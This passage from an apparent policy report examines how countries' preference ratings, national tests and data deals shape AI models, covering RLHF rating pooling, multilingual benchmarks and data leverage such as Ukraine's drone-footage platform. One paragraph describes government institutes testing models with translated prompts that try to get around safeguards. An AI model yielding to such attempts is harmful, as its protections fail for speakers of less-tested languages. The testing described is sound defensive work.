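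Zhang and colleagues also found a fault in the usual way of collecting ratings. When they had a model answer the same question four times, as developers typically do, only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. Raters who prefer such answers therefore usually have none to pick. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

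The diversity of the candidate answers made a large difference to what a model could learn. In a training test, an AI judge stood in for people with a particular set of values and picked answers for them. With ordinary candidates, the retrained models were hardly more likely than the originals to express those values. With diverse candidates, they expressed the values better than the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A government could therefore recruit a perfectly representative sample of its citizens and still teach the model little or nothing about their values if the developer showed them four versions of the same advice.

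Meta's public dataset, Community Alignment, uses the more diverse candidate answers. Its 3,603 raters came from the same five countries and earned $28 to $90 an hour. Two-thirds of their comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 questions, so researchers can see where raters disagree. The dataset has no raters from Africa or Asia outside India.

OpenAI has also asked the public about its rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive questions, and a version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI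 changed the Spec to address some of the disagreements, postponed changes for others and decided against changes for the rest.

The 80 per cent may overstate public support for the Spec. OpenAI chose the questions, and the model that applied the Spec had trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. The study also gave individual countries little influence. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of fewer than 40 for each of the other 18 countries. Everyone had to read English. OpenAI looked for preferences shared across the whole group, so a view common only in Kenya would have had little chance of changing anything.

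### Retraining a model on one country's preferences

Several research teams have trained separate versions of a model for different countries. They mostly use direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to RLHF that trains the main model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. This method uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as RLHF, so pooling ratings has the same effect.

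In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used the Community Alignment ratings to train five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one for each country. Each version then took tests of personality, cultural norms, values and morality while playing residents of its country with a given age, gender, ethnicity, education and political leaning. The scores measure how closely its answers matched real people's, and 1 is a perfect match.

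| Country | Llama before training | After training on the country's ratings | With written explanations added | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no national training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.522 | 0.683 | 0.726 | 0.642 |
| India | 0.490 | 0.653 | 0.738 | 0.646 |
| Brazil | 0.468 | 0.588 | 0.618 | 0.592 |
| France | 0.491 | 0.613 | 0.647 | 0.634 |
| Italy | 0.487 | 0.590 | 0.703 | 0.643 |

The ratings raised every score by 0.10 to 0.16. But Google's stronger general model, without any national training, did better than the retrained Llama for France and Italy and about equally well for India and Brazil. A country might get much the same benefit by waiting for a better model. The written explanations raised scores further, but they were speculative reasons, generated by another AI model, for why a person of that background might have made each choice. Some of the improvement may come from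 assumptions about Indians or Italians already built into that model.

These results also don't show how much of the gain is specific to each country. In their main comparison, Dey and colleagues score the Indian version only on how well it matches Indians. If the French version had matched Indians nearly as well, the model would mostly have learned how to answer like a survey respondent. The researchers also translated all the ratings into English, so the experiment can't show what a separate language adds.

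Agarwal and colleagues used an international values survey conducted face to face, which let them cover countries where raters are hard to find. They took 100 representative respondents from each of 20 countries and used language models to turn each person's survey answers into realistic questions with a preferred and a rejected reply. Nobody rated a model's answers, so the study tests national preference data in general rather than live ratings.

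The researchers trained versions of the same Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and gave each one 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay equal bonuses or reward the best workers. Retraining reduced the average distance from the country's measured values by between 15.7 per cent, for Japan, and 27.7 per cent, for India. Indian evaluators picked the retrained model's answer as more typical of their country 72 per cent of the time, and Japanese evaluators 71 per cent. Brazilian evaluators did so 58 per cent of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. The researchers had selected the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the change would be harder to notice in ordinary use.

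The five versions remained much more alike than the five countries are. They kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' measured values, so much of the improvement may be a shift that all five made together. When the researchers trained only on the preferred replies, the figure rose to 30 per cent. The training also hardly changed the models' answers on equality between men and women. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this is because moving closer to some countries would have meant breaking the model's existing safety rules.

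*Population Fidelity* (2026) found no national effect. After training aimed at German culture, a model represented Germans better in 18 of 48 comparisons (37.5 per cent) and people in other countries better in 38.0 per cent. A version for Mexico also represented Mexicans better in only 18 of 48 comparisons. Training on a country's data can evidently change a model without making it represent that country's people any better.

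Differences within a country can also carry over into a model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and retrained seven models on different groups' ratings of the same answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The gap between models trained on white and on Black raters' judgements was similar, and models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. If a ministry recruited mostly men, or mostly supporters of one party, as raters, some of their judgements would probably end up in the model as if they were the whole country's.

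### Taste, fluency and values

Critics of this approach argue that ratings are weak evidence of people's values, because people mostly reward good writing, neat layout or length. Some raters may have no real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, about a fifth, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

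Raters were also inconsistent in a second dataset, on the more serious question of how harmful requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, the same person's scores for them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests, because the more consistent raters tended to see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the remaining ratings would be better. They found that a rater's background hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

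Reward models can make the bias towards style worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on pairs of answers that differed in features such as length, structure and jargon. The models and judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time, and disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4 per cent of cases. Even if a government supplied thoughtful ratings, the resulting model could mainly learn to write in bullet points. Extra training on examples designed to correct the bias reduced the average error by only 6.9 per cent.

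The strong version of this objection is overstated. Ratings can record values, but only if the candidate answers are about equally well written and take different positions. In PRISM, formatting, length and refusals together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Zhang and colleagues' survey found large differences in values when people could choose between answers that expressed different values.

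Surveys may capture values better than ratings do. Indian evaluators found Agarwal and colleagues' survey-trained model more typical of India than one trained on Community Alignment ratings, by 62 per cent to 38. In Brazil the two did about equally well. PRISM's participants disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the importance of this at 54 on average, compared with scores in the high 80s for being factual, fluent and helpful.

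### Separate models and other voting rules

One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this for seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, South Africa and Mexico, but leaves out several others because they had too few participants. The benefit is modest so far. Dey and colleagues' national models predicted which of two answers PRISM's raters preferred 68.7 per cent of the time for Brazil and 64.2 per cent for India, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Both results were about 5 points better than Gemini's. Much of the remaining error probably reflects disagreement among Brazilians or among Indians, and a national reward model would treat a minority inside the country as a global one treats group B.

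A developer can also keep the disagreement in the data. Ali and colleagues compared several ways of combining ratings to make a model less toxic. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's verdict, a 53 per cent larger reduction. The extra examples that came from keeping every rating seem to explain little of this difference, because averaging the ratings left one example per answer, as majority voting did, and still reduced toxicity by 0.229. Training only on answers where all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, partly because raters disagreed about 85 per cent of the time, which left few examples. The test measured toxicity, so it doesn't show whether minorities got answers they liked better.

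Other researchers would replace the voting rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that weighting the comparisons differently can make the scores follow the majority's preferences, which the standard formula sometimes fails to do. This would fix the example with answers X, Y and Z but wouldn't help group B, the minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes that a model's answers reflect how many people hold each preference. With the pooled ratings from the first example, the model would give X about 67 per cent of the time and Y about 33 per cent, instead of almost always giving X.

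That is fairer to group B as a whole, but a woman in Manila who wants Y would still get X two times in three. Many people in group A would also get Y when they wanted X. To give both groups what they prefer, the model needs some sign of who is asking, such as the user's language, location or stated preference.

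## Which languages and countries models are tested on

Someone has to notice that a model's answers in a language are bad before a company can fix them. Much of what outsiders know about how well models perform in different languages comes from system cards, in which developers publish test results for a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and about two of them cover the model's performance across languages.

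### Counting coverage

Anyone can measure a developer's published evaluation coverage by listing the languages in its tests and adding up their first-language speakers. Including second-language speakers would count many people twice. Who wrote the questions also matters, because a test translated from English and a test written in the country can produce very different results for the same model.

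In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for Fable 5.1 on two multilingual tests. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) is a 42-language version of a standard English-language exam. MILU covers ten Indian languages and English. Both tests include Bengali, English, Hindi and Telugu, so together they cover 49 languages.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had also reported Claude Mythos 5's results on a third test, *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024). *INCLUDE* covers 44 languages, including 15 that the other two tests lack, such as Urdu, Kazakh, Hungarian and Estonian. Without it, Anthropic's published coverage fell from 64 languages in June to 49 in September, although the company may still run the test privately.

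OpenAI has published MMMLU, an English exam that professional translators put into 14 languages, and IndQA, a test of Indian culture. Google reported Gemini 3 Pro's results on MMMLU and Global PIQA, a common-sense test in more than 100 languages.

| Developer and model | Tests | Languages | First-language speakers | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Global MMLU, MILU | 49 | 5.2 billion | 94.0%, 93.0% |
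| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Global MMLU, MILU, INCLUDE | 64 | 5.4 billion | 93.2%, 92.9%, 90.5% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | MMMLU, IndQA | 23 | 4.4 billion | IndQA: 34.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | MMMLU, Global PIQA | Over 100 | Not estimated | 91.8%, 93.4% |

All three companies have released newer models since. Anthropic's is Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The speaker figures are rough and slightly overstate how many people the tests cover, because they include everyone who speaks some form of Arabic or Chinese, while most tests use only the standard written language.

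The 49 languages are less than 1 per cent of the world's roughly 7,000, but about 60 per cent of people speak one of them as a first language. Each further language adds fewer people. MMMLU's 14 languages are the first languages of about 3.6 billion people, and Global MMLU, with three times as many languages, reaches 4.9 billion. A good test costs about as much to write in Icelandic as in Japanese, so a company that chooses languages by number of customers will usually stop adding tests long before it reaches Icelandic.

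Test coverage varies widely among the languages of countries that have made or discussed deals with developers. Global MMLU includes Malay, Swahili and Shona, the most widely spoken languages of Malaysia, Kenya and Zimbabwe, but not Icelandic, Welsh, Estonian or Kazakh. None of Anthropic's three tests includes Ndebele, Zimbabwe's second-largest language. INCLUDE covers Estonian and Kazakh, but a developer that used it alone would test no language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

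### What an average hides

Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but the multilingual scores it publishes are averages. Fable 5.1 would still get 94.0 per cent on Global MMLU if it scored 95 per cent in 41 languages and 53 per cent in the 42nd. A gap that wide is unlikely in such a capable model, but nobody can rule it out from the average.

Separate scores for each language are far more useful to a government. In 2024 OpenAI worked with outside researchers and language facilitators to test GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On school science questions, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54 percentage points lower in Hausa than in English, while GPT-4o scored just under 20 points lower. Global PIQA, published in 2025, also found large gaps. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 points lower in some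 languages with little online text. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this test.

Scores near the top of a test's range are also a poor measure of progress. Fable 5.1 scored 0.4 points higher than its predecessor, Fable 5, on Global MMLU and 0.1 points higher on MILU. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in the original English MMLU contain errors, so a model that scores 94 per cent may have almost no room left to improve.

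Scores also vary with model size. Google's open Gemma 4 models score 88.4 per cent on MMMLU at the largest size and 67.4 per cent at the smallest. The smallest model is also worse in English, so language doesn't explain the whole gap. A health ministry with few chips might choose a smaller model that runs on a nurse's phone, and the largest model's score would be a poor guide to how well the smaller one answers.

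Global MMLU, MILU and INCLUDE are all multiple-choice tests, so they measure whether a model can understand a question and pick the right answer, but not how well it writes the language. In 2025, Icelandic researchers found a wide gap between how well models understand Icelandic and how well they write it, and the same is probably true of other small languages.

### Questions translated from English

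Global MMLU and MMMLU are based on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Its questions come from English-language sources, and some subjects, such as US history, are explicitly American.

Singh and colleagues measured how much of the exam depends on knowing a particular place or culture. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all, and asked 200 annotators to mark whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three annotators read each question, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it.

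By this measure, 28 per cent of the questions were culturally sensitive. The share was 68 per cent in the humanities and about 3 per cent in science and mathematics. Of the questions tied to one culture, 86.5 per cent concerned Western culture, 4 per cent South Asian culture and 1.1 per cent African culture. Nearly three-quarters of those about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. Of the questions tied to one region, 64.5 per cent were about North America and 20.4 per cent about Europe.

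A developer can therefore raise its model's Swahili score by teaching it more American history, but not by teaching it Kenyan land law. In the Moral Scenarios subject, the model must judge behaviour by "moral standards in the US". Translators keep that instruction in every language, so a high score in Malay on those questions shows that the model can describe American morals in Malay.

The 28 per cent figure may be too low for the exam as a whole, because the sample gave every subject equal weight. Moral Scenarios makes up about 6 per cent of the full exam but less than 2 per cent of the sample, and the annotators found all its sampled questions culturally sensitive.

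Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language, using the whole sample and parts of it. The ranking on culturally sensitive questions differed from the full ranking by an average of 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 for the remaining, culturally neutral questions. They conclude that cultural content distorts the rankings. However, some of the difference is surely due to the size of the groups. The culturally neutral questions make up 72 per cent of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. A fairer check would compare the culturally sensitive questions with a random set of the same size.

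Translation also adds errors. Professionals translated or corrected the questions in 14 of Global MMLU's languages and volunteers did so in 11, but 16 have only machine translations. Singh and colleagues found notable differences between models' results on human and machine translations. They consider scores uncertain for languages that have little online text and lack good human translations or corrections. A garbled question usually lowers a model's score, but a translation that stays too close to English could raise it, because the model has learned mostly from English. Automated checks may make such faults easier to find, and *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) applies them to a suite of translated tests for European languages.

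Singh and colleagues recommend that developers publish separate scores for the culturally sensitive and neutral questions, but Anthropic combines them. With separate scores, a reader could at least tell whether a model's mistakes in Yoruba were mostly on neutral subjects such as algebra or on questions about the United States.

### Questions written in the country

INCLUDE uses untranslated questions from academic and professional exams in the regions where people speak each language, so a model may have to know the rules that a local driver or pharmacist has to know. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 90.5 per cent on INCLUDE and 93.2 per cent on Global MMLU, which makes its error rate about 40 per cent higher on INCLUDE. The two tests cover different languages and subjects, so the cause could be weaker local knowledge or harder questions.

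Many past exam papers are on the web, often with the answers, so a model's pre-training data may include them. A high score on a real exam could then partly reflect memorization, although memorized answers to a pharmacy exam still contain some knowledge of pharmacy.

OpenAI paid 261 Indian experts to write 2,278 new questions for IndQA, a test it published in November 2025. The questions cover ten subjects, including food, religion, literature and everyday life. They are in 12 languages, counting English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The model being tested writes a full answer, which is closer to ordinary use than multiple choice. Another model marks the answer against the expert's criteria, such as the points a good answer should mention.

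GPT-5 scored only 34.9 per cent because OpenAI had tried the draft questions on its own best models and kept the ones that most of those models answered badly. This selection leaves room to measure later progress, but it means the score doesn't show how well GPT-5 answers ordinary questions about India. It also makes comparisons between companies unfair, since the questions target the weaknesses of OpenAI's models and not those of Google's or Anthropic's.

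A more basic limitation of local tests is that their scores can't be reliably compared across languages. If a model scores 90 per cent on Kazakh exams and 80 per cent on Estonian ones, the Estonian exams may just be harder. OpenAI warns against using IndQA to rank languages for this reason. Translated tests allow the comparison because the questions are the same, but many of the questions are about other countries. A government needs translated science questions to measure how much worse a model does in the local language than in English, and local questions to measure what it knows about the country.

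### Safety in different languages

A model may handle a dangerous request properly in English and badly in another language, because developers do most of their safety training and testing in English. Average results can hide these failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing the model on difficult conversations modelled on real use, across several categories of harm. A model could do well in a category overall and still fail in a language that supplies few of the conversations.

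In 2025 an international network of government AI institutes, led by Singapore's, checked for such differences by running the same safety tests on two open models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and an AI judge then assessed the answers.

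The institutes found that the safeguards' reliability differed by language, and that the pattern varied with the type of harm. They also found that the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. Developers rely on AI judges because human reviewers are slow and expensive. If both the model and the judge handle Telugu badly, a company could miss the model's failures in that language.

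Small differences between languages may be due to chance. If the 6,000 prompts were spread evenly, each language other than English had about 670, or about 130 for each type of harm. If a model answers acceptably 90 per cent of the time, the margin of error on 130 prompts is about 5 points either way, so scores of 93 per cent in French and 89 per cent in Malay could reflect no real difference. A fall from 95 to 80 per cent would be a real difference, with four times as many unacceptable answers.

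The network includes Kenya as well as richer members such as Japan, Canada and the European Union. A country without its own data centre can take part in this work by contributing translators and reviewers. But the institutes tested only open models that they could run themselves, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models would have done.

### Why a country might offer a test

A test may be the most useful thing a small country can contribute, partly because it is cheap. Suppose a ministry pays teachers, nurses and lawyers $40 an hour to write 1,000 questions, and each question takes an hour and a half, including a check by a second person. Creating the test costs $60,000. If a model writes 2,000 tokens per answer and its developer charges $25 per million tokens, running the test once costs $50.

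A thousand questions is a sensible size for a test. If a model gets 80 per cent of them right, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. With 200 questions it would be about 5.5 points, and the ministry would struggle to tell a modest improvement from luck.

The ministry can run the same test on every company's models, including those of companies it has no agreement with. It can also repeat the test after each update, since newer models aren't always better in a small language, as Miðeind found with Claude and Icelandic. A government with a record of scores could use it to choose a supplier, and companies that wanted its business would have a reason to improve their scores.

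A country would also give up very little by sharing test questions. A developer that receives a national corpus can copy it and train on it for years. A thousand questions of about 100 words each come to 100,000 words, roughly the length of one novel, which is almost useless for pre-training. The questions are valuable because the developer can use them to find where its model fails.

The kind of failure also suggests what else the country should offer: more text if the grammar is bad, local documents if the pension rules are wrong, or local people's ratings if the advice assumes an American family. A government that tests first can avoid handing over health records or newspapers that would not fix the problem.

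### How a national test can fail

Developers can train towards a published test, either deliberately, by writing practice material that resembles the questions, or accidentally, when copies of the questions end up in the web text they train on. Singh and colleagues worry that if companies tune their models to score well on translations of an American exam, that exam will become the standard for good performance in every language.

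A ministry can guard against developers training on its test questions by publishing 300 of them and keeping 700 private. If a model scores 92 per cent on the public questions and 78 per cent on equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set, knowingly or not. This protection is imperfect because the private questions reach the company's servers whenever the ministry runs the test there. The ministry would need the company to promise not to keep them, and should replace some of them every year so that the test stays useful.

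The ministry may also choose questions that flatter the government. It could ask when a dam opened and leave out how many villagers lost their homes. It could mark the official account of a massacre as the only correct answer, so a more truthful model would lose points. It could test only the majority's language. A developer that trained its model for such a test would raise the score while making the model worse for many of the country's people. Independent authors and a published sample of the questions would make these choices easier to spot, but a government that wants a flattering test is unlikely to allow either.

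Leaving the choice to a developer also has problems. OpenAI decided which experts wrote IndQA and which questions to keep, and Anthropic decided to stop publishing its INCLUDE score. Universities or an international group of institutes would have less to gain from a particular result than a ministry or a company would.

The most serious weakness is that a company can release a model despite a bad result. Developers do treat some tests as binding. OpenAI, for example, required GPT-6 Astra to pass what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation before its staff could use the model internally. A government could similarly ask that its national version of a chatbot reach an agreed score before opening to the public.

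No known deal contains such a rule, or even a duty to test in the partner's languages. Iceland came closest, since OpenAI's developers used Miðeind's tests as a guide, but OpenAI made no public promise to keep using them. Its general offer of a customised ChatGPT includes no explanation of how a government would check the result. The unpublished contracts may be stricter. Where they aren't, a government that paid for a localised chatbot may have no grounds for complaint if the chatbot speaks the language badly.

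## Who controls the data and the ratings after a deal

Once a developer has a country's data, the government can influence the developer only if the developer still needs something from that country. This depends largely on whether the data is a stock or a flow. A stock is a fixed dataset that a country hands over once, such as a newspaper archive or a voter roll. A flow is data that the country keeps generating and must keep supplying, such as new hospital records or users' reactions to a chatbot.

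### What a developer can keep

In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, guywj argues that pre-training is the worst stage at which to trade national data for access to AI. Training spreads each text's influence across billions of weights, where it mixes with the influence of the rest of the corpus. No separate part of the model contains the Icelandic novels, so the developer can't remove them and give them back. Deleting the files doesn't change the model. The only sure way to remove a text's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

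A government keeps more control if the system looks up documents for each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a lawyer in Almaty asks about inheritance, the system searches a database for the relevant statute and adds it to the question, and the model answers from it. The government can keep the database on its own servers, charge for each search and cut off a company that breaks the terms.

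Developers also need a continuing supply of feedback from deployed models. When a tax office uses an AI agent, this produces a record of where the agent fails and how staff correct it. The developer wants these records for its next model, and can get new ones only while the office keeps using the agent.

| Use of the data | What the developer keeps if access ends | What the country can still withhold |
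|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The trained model, and often a copy of the text | Newer text |
| Post-training | The tuned model and past ratings | Fresh ratings of newer models' answers |
| Live lookup | Little, if the contract bars it from storing results | Every further search |
| Feedback from use | Lessons from past work | Feedback on new models and tasks |

guywj goes slightly too far in writing that a country's leverage over a fixed dataset ends with the training run. Developers replace their models every few months, and each new model has to learn the language again. A contract could license a corpus for one named model and require the developer to delete its copy afterwards. But the government would struggle to check the deletion, and the company could have the old model write practice text for the new one.

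Live lookup has a different drawback in that it doesn't change the model's weights. A model that looks up Icelandic law in a database doesn't write better Icelandic as a result, and its answers still reflect the same assumptions about families. A government that wants to change the model everyone uses has to allow training on its data, and it can't withdraw the data afterward.

A flow of data also gives a country little leverage if nobody can shut it off. guywj's example is data from internet-connected devices, which thousands of private firms hold separately. Ordinary web text has the same weakness. Icelanders write more of it every day, but their government can't stop a foreign company from collecting it.

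### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Ukraine's arrangement relies on a flow of data that one institution controls. On 12 March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian companies and allied countries could train AI models on millions of drone videos from the war but could not take the videos away, as Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) explain in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*. The models are mostly computer vision systems for drones. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can recognise and follow a target by itself is more likely to hit it.

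The German broadcaster DW puts the collection at more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes added every day. By August, Avengers Labs, the training platform of Ukraine's defence ministry, had 5 million frames labelled with targets such as tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. At 25 frames a second, two million hours contain 180 billion frames. If both figures describe the same collection, people have labelled about one frame in 36,000. The labels are a large part of what Ukraine has to offer, because they record the judgement of people who can recognise a camouflaged gun from above.

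The ministry controls access in several steps:

1. A company applies, and the ministry checks that it has no Russian owners, managers or businesses and is not under sanctions.
2. The company signs a licensing agreement. A Cabinet resolution of March 2026 sets the terms.
3. The company trains and tests its model inside the platform, without direct access to the dataset and without being able to download it.
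4. The platform keeps receiving new footage, anonymised and delayed so that it doesn't endanger soldiers who are still fighting.
5. A single centre in the ministry runs the platform and can change or withdraw a partner's access.

Britain became the platform's first foreign partner. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI agreement with President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Those chosen must also pass Ukrainian export-control checks before they get access. By then more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models there and three of the resulting products were in use at the front, according to the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение (2026, *Велика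 Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs*).

#### What Ukraine gets

In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says it expects faster progress on autonomous systems and new technology for the front. Britain mainly offers expertise. In return for access to the data, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. One pilot project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard British military bases. Another explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Britain promises Ukraine no data centre or computing time in the announcement, so the agreement trades data for expertise and weapons technology rather than compute.

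Ukraine's restriction covers the videos but not what a model learns from them. A drone can't use a model that stays on a ministry server, so the trained weights have to leave the platform. If a British company trains a tank detector in October and Ukraine cuts off its access in November, the company still has the detector but can't keep it up to date.

How much that matters depends on how quickly an old model becomes useless. If a model's value halves every h months without new data, the share left after t months is:

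share left = 2^(−t/h)

A model whose value has a half-life of six months keeps 25 per cent of that value after a year without updates, compared with 87 per cent if the half-life is five years. Nobody has measured the half-life for drone footage, but it is probably short. According to an earlier UK government press release, drone technology changes every six weeks on average, and guywj argues that a model trained on footage from 2023 is much less useful against the jamming of 2025.

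#### How strong Ukraine's position is

Steckler and Winter-Levy think the arrangement makes good use of Ukraine's limited leverage. Ukraine depends too heavily on its partners to threaten to cut them off completely, but it can make it harder for them to leave. They acknowledge that the United States and Israel have their own combat data, that synthetic data is improving, and that partners may invest in alternatives if Ukraine restricts access too much. They think the American and Israeli data is a poor substitute because most of it comes from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker opponents. A lasting peace would also weaken Ukraine's position, since there would be little new footage.

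The ministry also has less control over the data than the platform's rules suggest. Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, and the earlier British press release described sending datasets from the front to British manufacturers. Ukraine can't take back any copies it has already sent. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. If the company got this footage from someone other than the ministry, developers can get combat data without following the ministry's rules.

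Ukraine also depends on a foreign supplier for part of this work. Its second secure training environment, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the American company Palantir, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). The ministry decides who gets access, but it would need Palantir's cooperation, or a replacement, to keep the system running.

#### Why other countries may find it hard to copy

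A locked training platform needs computing power, which a country seeking a data-for-compute bargain lacks. The amount depends on the model. A government with 1,000 H100 chips, each running at 35 per cent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about nine years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a leading model's training. The same chips could continue the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on a 10-billion-token national corpus in about an hour and a half, assuming four passes over the corpus and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

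A small state could therefore run a locked platform for drone vision, speech recognition or localising a small open model, and for some post-training of a larger one. A company with a leading model whose weights are secret would have to bring them into a building the state controls, and it might well refuse for fear of theft.

### Health records

Health records look like an even better asset than drone footage. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) produces new records every day for tens of millions of people, and a rival can't easily collect the equivalent in the United States, which has no national health service. But guywj argues that a developer could get enormous value from one bulk training run and then do without updates for years.

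The half-life formula helps to explain why. Most of what doctors know about diabetes or broken hips was also true five years ago, so a model trained on old records remains useful. If the model's value halves every ten years, it keeps 93 per cent of that value after one year without new records and 71 per cent after five. The developer would then lose very little if the government carried out its threat to end access. A new disease would change this quickly, since a model trained only on records from 2019 would have no information about Covid-19, but a government can't plan its bargaining around a pandemic.

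guywj's remedy is to keep the training on NHS infrastructure, to structure the deal around continuing access, and to secure British control of intellectual property in the resulting tools. The last part matters most for data that ages slowly. A country that can't make the developer come back for more records can still own part of the model, or collect a share of what it earns.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London have already trained a model, called Foresight, inside NHS England's secure system, using de-identified records of about 57 million people. The records and the model both stayed in that system. In 2025 NHS England paused the project after doctors' representatives objected that they had not been properly consulted about this use of patients' records. Keeping the records inside the system had not settled whether anyone had the authority to train on them.

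### The people and companies that hold a rating

A rating is much smaller than a health record, but more parties handle it. Suppose a retired teacher in Mombasa compares two answers in Swahili about whether a widow should keep her husband's land. She prefers the one that tells the widow to assert her legal rights and writes a sentence explaining why.

A rater in Kenya probably has the least control of anyone involved. Her contract usually assigns her work to the company that pays her. Kenya's data protection law gives her rights over identifying information such as her name and location, but these are hard to use once the company has replaced her name with a number. She usually can't find out which model her ratings helped train.

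The labelling firm, the contractor that recruits raters, holds the fullest record. It records who each rater is, where they live, how long they took and how often they agree with other raters. It may send the developer only the two answers a rater compared and the one they chose, without the country label that would let a model learn how Kenyans' preferences differ from other people's.

The firm can also change owners. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, one of the largest labelling firms, for about $14 billion. According to press reports, Google and OpenAI, both customers of Scale, then cut back their work with it or planned to. Leading developers evidently did not want a competitor to hold a large stake in the firm that handled their ratings. If such a firm holds a government's ratings, the government could lose control of them in a sale it has no say in, unless its contract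 covers a change of ownership.

Once the developer has trained on a rater's choice between two answers, deleting that choice changes neither the reward model nor the chatbot. The developer can also reuse the rating for later models, but it becomes less useful as those models stop producing answers like the two she compared. A developer that wants feedback on its newest model therefore needs a continuing supply of new ratings.

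A cloud company may store all of this without having the right to train on it. Encryption protects the stored files, and the customer can keep the keys. But the computer ordinarily has to decrypt the data to process it, so the customer also has to trust whoever runs the machines.

The Kenyan government may have organised and paid for the exercise and still receive only a report. To use the ratings with another developer, it needs a contract that gives it a complete copy, including the questions, all the candidate answers and the raters' backgrounds. The candidate answers can be a problem because some developers' terms restrict using their models' output to train competing models.

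### What the developers' terms allow

Users of a national chatbot also produce feedback, and the type of account determines whether it reaches the developer's shared model. The table gives the standard terms of three leading developers as of late 2025, though a government can negotiate different ones.

| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | May train on chats unless the user opts out | Trains on chats if the user's setting allows it | May train on chats unless the user turns off saved activity |
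| Business | No training by default | No training by default | No training of general models without permission |
| Education | No training by default | No training by default | No training of general models without permission |
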